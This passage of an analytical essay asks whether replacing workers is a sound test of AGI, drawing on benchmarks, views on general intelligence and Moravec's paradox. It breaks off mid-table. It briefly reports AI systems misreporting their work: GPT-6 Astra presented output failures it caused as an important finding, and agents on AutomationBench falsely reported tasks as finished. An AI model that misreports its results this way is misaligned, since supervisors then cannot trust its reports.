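In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model.

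The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

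One of Astra's mistakes shows the difference. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A supervisor who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step of one task and removed it from the test. This is sensible for an employer, but it makes the score harder to interpret, as updating Nilsson's list of jobs would.

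In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Because Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work, its results may not hold for an insurance office. But its judges knew what they needed the work for, which outside graders would have to guess.

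Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that GDPval misses something, because models reached parity with experts soon after the test came out while AI's economic effects remained muted. The conclusion may be right, but this argument for it is weak. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so small effects in the first year would be expected even if GDPval measured ability perfectly. Epoch's trials on its own work are better evidence, since they don't depend on how fast other firms adopt AI.

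### Why small error rates matter

A machine can be good at every step of a job and still usually fail to complete it correctly. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the machine gets each one right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the machine will complete the job correctly about 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. To complete the job correctly 95% of the time, the machine has to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

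Mistakes do less harm in real work when somebody notices them. If an AI system fixes half of its own mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it completes a 20-step task correctly 60% of the time instead of 36%. The false reports of success on AutomationBench are so damaging because an agent that wrongly reports a task as finished doesn't go back to fix its mistakes.

The non-profit METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how a model's success rate changes with the time people need. A model's 50% task length is how long people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. When METR introduced this measure in March 2025, the best model's 50% length was just under an hour, but its 80% length was about 15 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks.

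A simple model gives a similar ratio. If a machine has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 80% length is about a third of its 50% length, and its 99% length is about a seventieth. A machine with a 50% length of ten hours would then have an 80% length of a little over three hours and a 99% length of about nine minutes.

The Center for AI Safety decided against using task length as a measure on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) because success there does not fall as projects get longer. The models it tested cannot yet transcribe music, which a professional can sometimes do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours.

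Unreliable work can still be useful if a person checks it. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model, reviews the result and does the task alone if it isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes seven hours by hand and the review takes one. If the model succeeds half the time, the expert spends one hour reviewing and an average of three and a half hours redoing failures, for a total of four and a half. Using the model saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in seven, or about 14%. A model may therefore be useful at success rates that would be unacceptable in an employee. However, the calculation assumes that the expert spots every failure, and the process still requires an expert.

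Brand and Burnham expect this kind of arrangement to spread even if models reach the top of all three tests in their comparison. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, much as programmers already do.

### Longer work, and what the tests leave out

Running a business is a harder test of reliability because mistakes carry over from one week to the next. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people filled the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and for a time told them to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop lost money, but results improved later that year when Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools. The shop was far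 smaller than the $1 million business in Suleyman's test, and none of the decisions it required was difficult on its own.

None of the benchmarks above involves physical work, so they would not cover about a third of the jobs on Nilsson's original list. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve talking to other people, using a company's private software or relying heavily on unwritten know-how. Most of the 20 tasks O*NET lists for pharmacists involve handling medicines or dealing with people, so GDPval could cover only a small part of that job.

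The tests are also short compared with employment. An RLI project ends when the agent delivers it, and AutomationBench creates a new company for every task. A bookkeeper who has been with a firm for five years knows which customers pay late and which of the owner's instructions to question. The scores reflect almost none of this kind of knowledge, because each task starts from nothing and nobody checks whether the hundredth goes better than the first. Epoch's trials come closest to testing this kind of learning, since some tasks required models to pick up the organisation's style from examples. The models did worse on those than on clearly defined work such as coding. Nilsson wanted machines that people could teach a job, and a model could do well on most of these tests even if nobody could teach it one.

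Employers also pay people to be responsible for their work. An accountant has to answer questions about a set of accounts months later, and may lose clients or a licence if they contain errors. When a model gets a GDPval task wrong, it loses one comparison. Its win rate doesn't show how serious its mistakes are or who would cover the losses, and an employer would need to know both before deciding whether to use it.

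## Whether replacing workers is a sound measure of general intelligence

Using an employment test to detect AGI assumes that machines could do most paid work only if they had general intelligence, and that a machine with general intelligence would replace most workers, or at least be able to. If either assumption is wrong, machines without general intelligence might pass the test or a machine with it might fail.

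Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned, and could probably have learned something else instead. A chess program's skill comes mostly from the intelligence of its programmers. Engineers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data, and the program may still be unable to learn anything else.

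A machine can be better than every person at one task and unable to do a slightly different one. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a champion Go program built for the standard 19×19 board. It could not play on a 20×20 board, although a human beginner might play a whole game on one without noticing the difference. Davis was writing about the systems of around 2020, and current models are much more flexible.

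### Many narrow machines

Jobs are more varied than games, but machines built for single tasks can still take over most of the work people do, as happened in farming, which employed most people in 1800. Since then, tractors have taken over ploughing, combine harvesters reaping and threshing, and milking machines milking. None of these machines can do another's work or learn a new trade. Together they do most of what most people did two centuries ago, but all the general ability involved belonged to the engineers who designed them one at a time.

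Narrow machines might not be able to repeat their success on farms in a modern economy, because much farm work was physical and repetitive. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, expect specialised systems to do better than general ones. They argue that a system with limited resources gains by concentrating on a few tasks, and that training it on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and owes its success partly to a design made for that one problem. In office work, though, the same few general-purpose models can already draft a contract, fix a program and prepare a quote, so specialised systems aren't the only possible way to replace workers.

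The simplest way to fix the test is to require one system to do all the jobs. This excludes the farm machines, but it is hard to say what counts as one system. A company could put 1,500 specialised programs behind a single interface that forwards each request to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models already send each query to specialised parts of themselves. Even an undivided model could have learned each job from a separate set of training data, and Chollet's objection would then apply to its skill at every job.

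A better fix is to test whether a system can learn a job that its developers did not prepare it for, as Nilsson wanted an "educable" system to do. Examiners could pick occupations at random after the developers had finished. They would give the system the manuals, demonstrations and weeks of supervision that a new employee gets, then judge its work by the employer's usual standard.

Two systems can do the same number of jobs, but only one that readily learns new jobs has much claim to general intelligence. Suppose each system can do 60 of the 100 jobs on a list, and the examiners add ten new ones. The first system learns eight of them from a month of ordinary training, while the second learns none until its developers have spent a year collecting data.

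It is hard to decide what counts as the same training. A new employee has had decades of life and schooling, while a language model has processed more text than anyone could read. Chollet's formal definition of intelligence is meant to allow for such differences. It is based on how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, given what the system knew at the start and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. But a person's upbringing and a model's training data are hard to put on one scale. Examiners could instead count only job-specific training, although this would favour a model whose training data already included every textbook on the subject. They could reduce that advantage by choosing jobs that are very new or peculiar to one firm.

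With those precautions, a collection of narrow machines would fail the test, and skill gained from extensive training on particular jobs would help little. The test would also be slow and expensive.

### Work that loses its value

*On the "economic definition" of AGI* (Togelius, 2024) objects to OpenAI's definition for a different reason. Once machines outperform people at some kind of work, it becomes less economically valuable, and people find other things to do. Someone a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined that few people would farm and that others would be rheumatologists or software developers. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they invented in response to it.

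Togelius also imagines taking a language model into the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. It could not sow fields or milk cows, and the economy could support only a few advisers. The model would be as capable as it is today, but it would not come close to outperforming people at most valuable work. The economic definition therefore depends on the time and culture in which it is applied.

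Fixing the list of jobs in advance answers Togelius's objection that the jobs keep changing, but it makes the problem of narrow machines worse. The farm machines would pass a test based on a list from 1800, and developers could use a published list to choose which skills to build into their systems. Ordinary software might also automate half of the listed jobs over 50 years without anybody building a system that could learn a job.

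The test could instead count work after displaced workers have found new jobs. To pass, machines would have to do most of the valuable work in the economy at that point. Farm machines fail this version, as they should, because they do only a small part of the work in a modern economy.

Togelius would presumably reply that no machine could pass the test. The history he cites supports this only in part, because it concerns machines that could not learn new trades. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because harvesters could not do the work there. If a machine could learn a new occupation as quickly as a person, it could take over new jobs about as fast as people thought of them. The continual appearance of new jobs would then make the test more informative, since developers cannot collect training data for a job that does not exist yet.

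Waiting for the economy to adjust could take decades. Statisticians would also need some way to value work that machines had made cheap, the same problem as in the imaginary economy of 100 workers. Togelius's objection therefore still holds as a practical one, because nobody could use this version of the test to establish that AGI had recently arrived.

### Machines that change the job

Both repairs assume that a machine replaces a worker by doing the worker's job. Davis points out that new technology often transforms the whole process instead, so measuring a machine's human-level abilities may be "entirely irrelevant" to predicting how far it will replace people.

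Office typing is an example. The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* describes how preparing documents once took an enormous amount of work by specialised staff, most of them women. Word processors removed much of that work, though they could do nothing else a typist did, such as answer the telephone. Similarly, Walgreens moved bottle filling to another building instead of putting a robot behind the pharmacy counter.

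Employers can also arrange work to suit a limited machine. Davis suggests keeping an AI program within its speciality, giving it only inputs it can handle, and either avoiding its worst errors or catching them. People's planning then makes up for abilities the machine lacks, so a high rate of replacement might reflect how well people reorganised the work as much as how intelligent the machines are.

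*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it performs a job without revealing that it is an AI and the employer then hires it. An employer who thinks the candidate is a person has no reason to redesign the job around a machine, so the test largely answers Davis's objection, at least for remote jobs in which a machine could pass as a person. The agent would have to pass in many occupations to show breadth, because a very narrow system could still be hired for one job.

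However, keeping jobs fixed makes the test worse at forecasting employment, because real employers redesign jobs. One test probably can't both measure general intelligence and forecast employment well.

### Intelligent but not employed

The claim that a general intelligence would replace most workers is false if "replace" means that employers install it. Suppose a system could learn any office job but cost $80 an hour to run, while the workers cost $30. Few employers would use it. If the running cost then fell to $20, the system might displace millions of people without having become any more intelligent. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) presents a model of the economy that separates what AGI can do from what firms use it for. The share of tasks that AGI can do sets a ceiling on automation, and firms move towards that ceiling only gradually once the machine costs no more than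 the workers.

The law can have the same effect. A government might require a licensed person to approve every prescription, however good the machine is. Some customers might insist on a human therapist or waiter. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers excluded deployment from the criteria in their "Levels of AGI" framework because legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use.

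The natural reply is to count the work machines can do, as Nilsson did, rather than the work they have taken over. Price and law then no longer matter. Customer preference is harder to remove, because if people are paying for a human's company, a machine can't supply it even in principle. Grace's surveys of AI experts avoid this problem by excluding tasks in which being human is an advantage.

Failing at physical work is weak evidence against a machine's intelligence. A system without hands can't lay bricks, but neither can somebody paralysed from the neck down, and nobody would conclude that such a person lacks general intelligence. Examiners could leave out physical jobs, but this would remove about a third of Nilsson's list. They could instead let the system control a standard robot. The result would then depend partly on the quality of the robot's hands, but the test would at least distinguish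 a system that knew how to lay bricks and had poor hardware from one that did not know how.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, rejects all economic criteria. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he dismisses profit because iPhones would meet that criterion, and he criticizes the percentage of jobs displaced for "mixing together facts about capital and wages with cognition". The second objection is a good argument against counting lost jobs, but it is weaker against counting jobs that machines could do, since that count need not depend on wages.

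### Measures that leave out employment

Researchers have proposed several measures of general intelligence that don't depend on the labour market. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares three of the best known and concludes that each measures a different quantity. They can therefore give different results for the same system without any of them being wrong.

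**Efficiency at learning.** Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure how well a system learns, using puzzles that require very little background knowledge. ARC Prize, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle experience or ability. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A player who needs fewer actions has worked out the game from less experience.

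ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup with features its developer designed for managing long tasks. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's features also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long. With these features and its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

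Later models show similar gaps. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with Faisal's (2026) figures for newer models, from *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The standard setup is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under those conditions. But an employer would use whatever setup worked best, so the higher scores are more relevant to paid work. They also seem a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official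 leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than the employment test to measuring what Chollet means by intelligence, but it covers only a narrow range of tasks, games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A job takes weeks to learn instead of minutes, the goal may change halfway through, and a worker has to reuse what they learn. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that solves an original ARC puzzle has learned a rule it can apply to closely related problems, or can only produce the right answer to that puzzle.

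The benchmark also shows that a system can score very high and still be expensive compared with people. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for more than 1,000 completed games at the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers.

**A profile of mental abilities.** *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests for people. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the profiles are still informative because both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

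Developers work around such gaps, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time, which may be enough for a task that takes an afternoon. They expect this method to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A year in the job would probably reveal the missing ability, which a short work test would not detect.

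Averaging the ten areas can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds by treating general intelligence as adequate ability in every area, and examines how scores change under different ways of combining them. If nine areas score 100% and one scores zero, for example, the ordinary average is 90%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero. An employer's rating of a bookkeeper who forgot everything overnight would be closer to zero than to 90%.

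Marcus signed the paper but has reservations, because companies can tune their models to benchmarks and the weights are fairly arbitrary. The score isn't meant to predict automation. Hendrycks and colleagues call systems "Replacement AI" if they do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They say it could arrive before or after AGI, which amounts to rejecting both claims behind the employment test.

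The Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises an "emerging" AGI as roughly comparable to an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is rated virtuoso in performance but narrow in breadth.

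Even the "competent" level is a higher standard than Nilsson's, because many skilled adults below the 50th percentile do their jobs acceptably. But Nilsson's test covers more kinds of work. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes a "general" system in the DeepMind framework as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical ability makes a system more general but is not required.

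Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, criticise the decision to leave out physical tasks as unexplained, since these seem no harder to define or measure than mental ones. They see it as a judgement about which tasks are valuable. A paralysed person can be intelligent without being able to do physical work, which is one reason to leave physical tasks out of a measure of intelligence but a poor reason to leave them out of a claim about "most work". A company that left them out of such a claim without saying so would make its machines look closer to replacing the workforce than they are.

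Google DeepMind has since proposed a more detailed set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing measures, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

An employment test has the advantage that examiners can use it without a complete theory of cognition. Davis notes that exams for people leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, such as basic common sense, and seldom reward admitting ignorance. A job requires these abilities whether or not anyone has listed them, and an employer soon notices when they are missing.

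### Whether people are general

The rival measures mostly use people as the standard for general intelligence. Goldfeder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and their colleagues argue that people are not general either. Evolution made humans good at the things that helped them survive, and they notice little of what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily, so the researchers conclude that he is good only by human standards.

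Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. They argue that a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

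This dispute is largely about the word "general", but it affects what the employment test can show. Every job on Nilsson's list is one that people can do well enough to be paid for. The list therefore samples only human abilities, and a machine gets no credit for predicting the shapes of proteins if nobody could do that by hand. A machine that passed would have about as broad a range of abilities as people have. Nilsson called his goal "human-level" AI, so this is a weak objection to his version of the test.

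Goldfeder and colleagues call OpenAI's definition "not assessable" because a test of it would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks. They would rather measure how quickly a system learns useful new skills, whether or not people have those skills. For jobs that people do, their measure is close to the repaired employment test, in which a system has to learn an unfamiliar job.

### AGI as an economic term

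Another response is that the employment test doesn't measure intelligence and was never meant to. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. She considers general intelligence an outdated scientific idea that refers to nothing real. 4gravitons has a lot of sympathy for this as a point about science, but argues that AGI still makes sense as a kind of product.

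AGI could be a machine that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring somebody. The word processor is a similar case. People know what a word processor is, even though there is no single scientific ability called "processing words". It changed office work without covering everything a secretary did, and people still earn a living by writing.

The best defence of economic definitions is probably that they suit economic questions. Someone who wants to know whether wages will fall has little reason to care whether one system does the work or a thousand do, or how the machines learned it. But accepting this defence means giving up the inference from work to intelligence, so a company that relied on it could not cite sales or lost jobs as evidence that it had built a mind like a person's.

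The defence also depends on the factual claim that many intellectual tasks come "bundled together", so that a machine able to do some of them can do many others. If so, one product could take over tasks in many occupations at about the same time. Otherwise, automation will look more like the history of farming, where each kind of work needed a new machine.

### What a pass and a fail would show

If a collection of machines could do most of the jobs on a fixed list, employers would no longer need people for those jobs, at least technically. This could change the economy enormously, but it would not be evidence that any of the machines could learn a job not on the list.

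A single system that learned most jobs with about as much training as people get would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence, especially if some of those jobs appeared after its developers had built it. It would still be evidence only of human-level breadth. It would also not convince someone who thinks intelligence requires consciousness or a particular way of thinking, because an employment test measures only the work.

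The significance of a failure depends on its cause. If a system can do the work but is too expensive, or the law forbids it, the failure is not evidence about its intelligence. If it understands a physical job but its robot keeps dropping things, the problem may be the robot. But if it has the files, the software and a patient supervisor, and still can't learn bookkeeping from training that is enough for most people, that is good evidence that it lacks some part of general intelligence. Examiners would have to record why a machine failed at each job, because a score of 40% doesn't show why it failed the other 60%.

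## Physical work: why movement and perception are hard to automate

About a third of the jobs on Nilsson's list are mainly physical. Since the early days of AI, some researchers have expected machines to take longest to master this kind of work. Herbert Simon, who forecast in 1965 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do, had considered in a 1960 essay which work people would keep. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) revisits the essay. Simon thought that engines had already replaced people as a source of power, and that machines had taken over many simple, repetitive sequences of looking, deciding and moving a hand.

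People kept their greatest comparative advantage, the work they were relatively best at, in flexible problem-solving and flexible use of their senses and hands. They could also walk over rough ground to wherever the work was.

In the same essay, Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. Even then, people could keep some of the work. If computers were 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon expected firms to employ proportionally fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

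Simon expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but he wrote, "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs." A decade was far too short, but experiments with robots soon suggested he was right that perception and movement would be harder to automate.

### Moravec's paradox

*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes some of these experiments. In about 1965, researchers began connecting computers to cameras and mechanical arms. A computer receives a good picture as about a million numbers, each giving the shade or colour of one point. Finding a teacup or a screwdriver among these numbers was so difficult that the first programs worked only with bright blocks on a dark table. The computers were more powerful than those that had done well at chess, geometry and calculus, but they found and grabbed a block only some of the time.

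Mobile robots were even slower. The Stanford Cart, which researchers used until 1980, travelled a metre at a time and spent about 15 minutes computing before each move. It took about five hours, the full life of its batteries, to cross a large room. By 1984 Moravec's group had a robot that could cross a room in under an hour.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. Other researchers made similar observations in the 1980s, and the pattern became known as Moravec's paradox.

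Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has improved the parts of the brain that do it. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, reasoning seems especially difficult only because people are bad at it. A person doing long multiplication uses billions of neurons to handle about one digit a second, and even a very simple electronic circuit is faster. Seeing a cup and picking it up feels effortless because the brain does nearly all the work unconsciously.

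### Erdil's version of the argument

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this explanation but points out that a skill's age alone can't be the reason. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He offers a longer argument, which he calls speculative.

The argument starts by comparing how much information the brain and the genome hold. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. At one byte per connection, recording the strength of every connection would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. The correct figure is 750 megabytes, because DNA has four possible bases and each pair therefore carries two bits. This correction doesn't affect the argument, since 100 terabytes is still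 more than 100,000 times as much.

The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections. Erdil concludes that it must describe more general things, such as the brain's layout, how the brain learns and some basic instincts. If so, evolution has been improving the design of a learning system, and each person's brain has to learn most of the details during life.

Next, Erdil estimates how much computation this learning takes. Each synapse fires between one and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one operation. With 100 trillion synapses, that makes 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10^9) seconds, so the total is 10^23 to 10^25 operations. According to Erdil, the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as the brain, and far more data. If they were still worse than people at some tasks, the brain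 must have better methods for them.

The brain has better methods for only some tasks. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer hard questions about them, which no person can do. Erdil expects the brain's methods to be best when a skill is old and being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old but met the second condition only recently, because an animal gains little from communicating very well if the rest of its species communicates badly. Advanced reasoning is too new to meet the first condition.

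The last step explains why the paradox is surprising. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, and long, strong selection narrows that gap by making nearly everybody good at a skill. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anybody else's. So chess looks harder than speaking, and speaking looks harder than controlling one's muscles, though Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. He suggests using the gap between typical and top performers, after equal amounts of training, to estimate how early machines will be able to do a task.

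Erdil predicted that the following work would be automated relatively early, at least in part:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering, for which there is also plenty of training data
- novels, music and digital art, where buyers don't need the artist to be human
- much of the work of senior managers that they can do remotely, although he expected people to keep the posts for legal and social reasons

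He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be replaced later because their work requires dexterity. He left out some jobs done in person, such as teaching and pharmacy, because he thought they didn't need complex perception or movement. That seems right about pharmacists, since only four of the 20 tasks O*NET lists for them are mainly physical. But nine are mainly social, so their job might be hard to automate for a reason mostly missing from his argument.

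### Objections to the evolutionary argument

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) starts from the same fact about the genome but argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth, not from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' kind. The genome is too small to list every connection, but it can hold rules for making them. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" could wire up a brain of any size, though only a simple one.

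In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules could produce a useful skill. They trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 98% accuracy. They then trained a second network, about 322 times smaller, to generate the connections of the first. A network with these generated connections scored 94% before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random guessing. When the second network was 1,038 times smaller than the first, the score was 79%.

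This shows that a small "genome" can encode a skill, which weakens Erdil's inference that the brain must learn nearly everything within a lifetime. But reading digits is much simpler than walking, and a human genome would need to compress the brain's wiring by a factor of 100,000 or more. After their head start, the compressed networks learned no faster than ordinary ones.

Zador and Erdil agree that skills that evolved long ago should be hard to reproduce, but they differ on what engineers are missing. On Erdil's view, it is mostly better ways of learning. If Zador is right, a robot's training has to supply what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in childhood. Engineers would have to do this only once, because they can copy the result to every robot.

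Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the paradox exists. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is. Others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, so they show the pattern Moravec described whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

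This is a good objection to the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is less damaging to a claim about jobs, because researchers did not choose the tasks in a list of occupations for being interesting. Some researchers have since used the paradox to rank occupations, but those rankings can't test the paradox because they assume it.

Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was once a common example of a skill that was easy for humans and hard for machines. Then, in about 2012, neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s and graphics chips that made them practical. Vision's long evolutionary history was no guide to when this would happen, so the age of a skill may suggest that it is hard for machines, but we can't use it to predict when they will acquire it.

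A small gap in ability between people can mean that a task is either very easy or very hard for machines, which is a problem for Erdil's use of this variation. Nearly every adult plays noughts and crosses equally well because the game is simple, not because evolution prepared anyone for it. One reader of Erdil's essay also pointed out that hardly anybody could match an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another replied that gymnastics isn't an ancient skill, whereas walking and running are. A healthy person can walk a marathon in about nine hours, only four and a half times as long as the fastest runners take, but would still lose to a top chess player if given four and a half times as long to think.

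A finishing time and a chess result measure different things, which makes the marathon comparison less convincing. If marathons were scored only by wins, as chess is, an ordinary runner would also lose every race against the champion. Using variation in performance to rank jobs would require a common scale for plumbers and programmers, and some way to allow for different amounts of training. Erdil treats this variation as one signal among many and says it doesn't always work well.

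### Explanations that don't depend on evolution

Robots may lag behind chatbots for more ordinary reasons, one of which is a shortage of data. AI companies could train chatbots on the enormous amount of text people had already put online, but nobody kept similar records of how hard a plumber grips a wrench. Video shows how a hand moves but not the forces involved, so robotics companies often have people operate robots by remote control and record the results, which takes at least an hour of somebody's time for each hour of data.

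Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, explain that engineers need examples of the many situations a machine might meet, both to train it and to check whether it copes. A handwriting program, for instance, needs samples of many people's writing. A robot that has practised in only one kitchen lacks this variety, like a handwriting program trained on one person's writing.

Another explanation is cost. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year, for a total of $30,000 a year. It replaces a worker who costs $40,000 a year. If the robot works as fast as the worker, the employer saves $10,000 a year. If it works at half the speed for the same hours, the employer needs two robots and loses $20,000 a year. Running the slow robot for a second shift would make it worthwhile, but only if there is enough work for it. With software, a company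 can run another copy of a model without building another robot.

Safety concerns also slow the adoption of robots. A robot that drops a patient can't undo the mistake the way a writer can correct a draft before sending it. Any robot strong enough to lift a person can also injure one, so employers often need barriers, low speeds or very high reliability before they can use it near people.

The fourth explanation, which Moravec gave in 1984, is that a robot that travels keeps meeting things its programmers did not expect. An arm on an assembly line meets nearly the same conditions again and again, so a method designed for the usual case works better there than a general one that takes more resources. He imagined a travelling robot sent down a corridor to fetch a cup from behind the third door. It misses the second door because of a poster and bad lighting, so it goes through the fourth door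 towards a staircase it can't use. Mud, worn tyres and bumps to the camera also gradually make the robot's measurements less accurate.

According to Simon, engineers can deal with unpredictable surroundings by making the machine more adaptable or by making the surroundings simpler. Langlois uses the example of crossing rough country. Explorers walked and climbed, using the body's ability to adapt, but railway companies laid tracks so that a fast, inflexible machine could make the journey. Factories similarly remove most of the variation and employ people to deal with what is left.

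These explanations can all be partly true, but they differ on what should happen if data from robots become plentiful.

| Main obstacle | What to expect if robot data become plentiful |
|---|---|
| The brain's better learning methods (Erdil) | Robots improve because data make up for worse methods, but they need much more practice than people |
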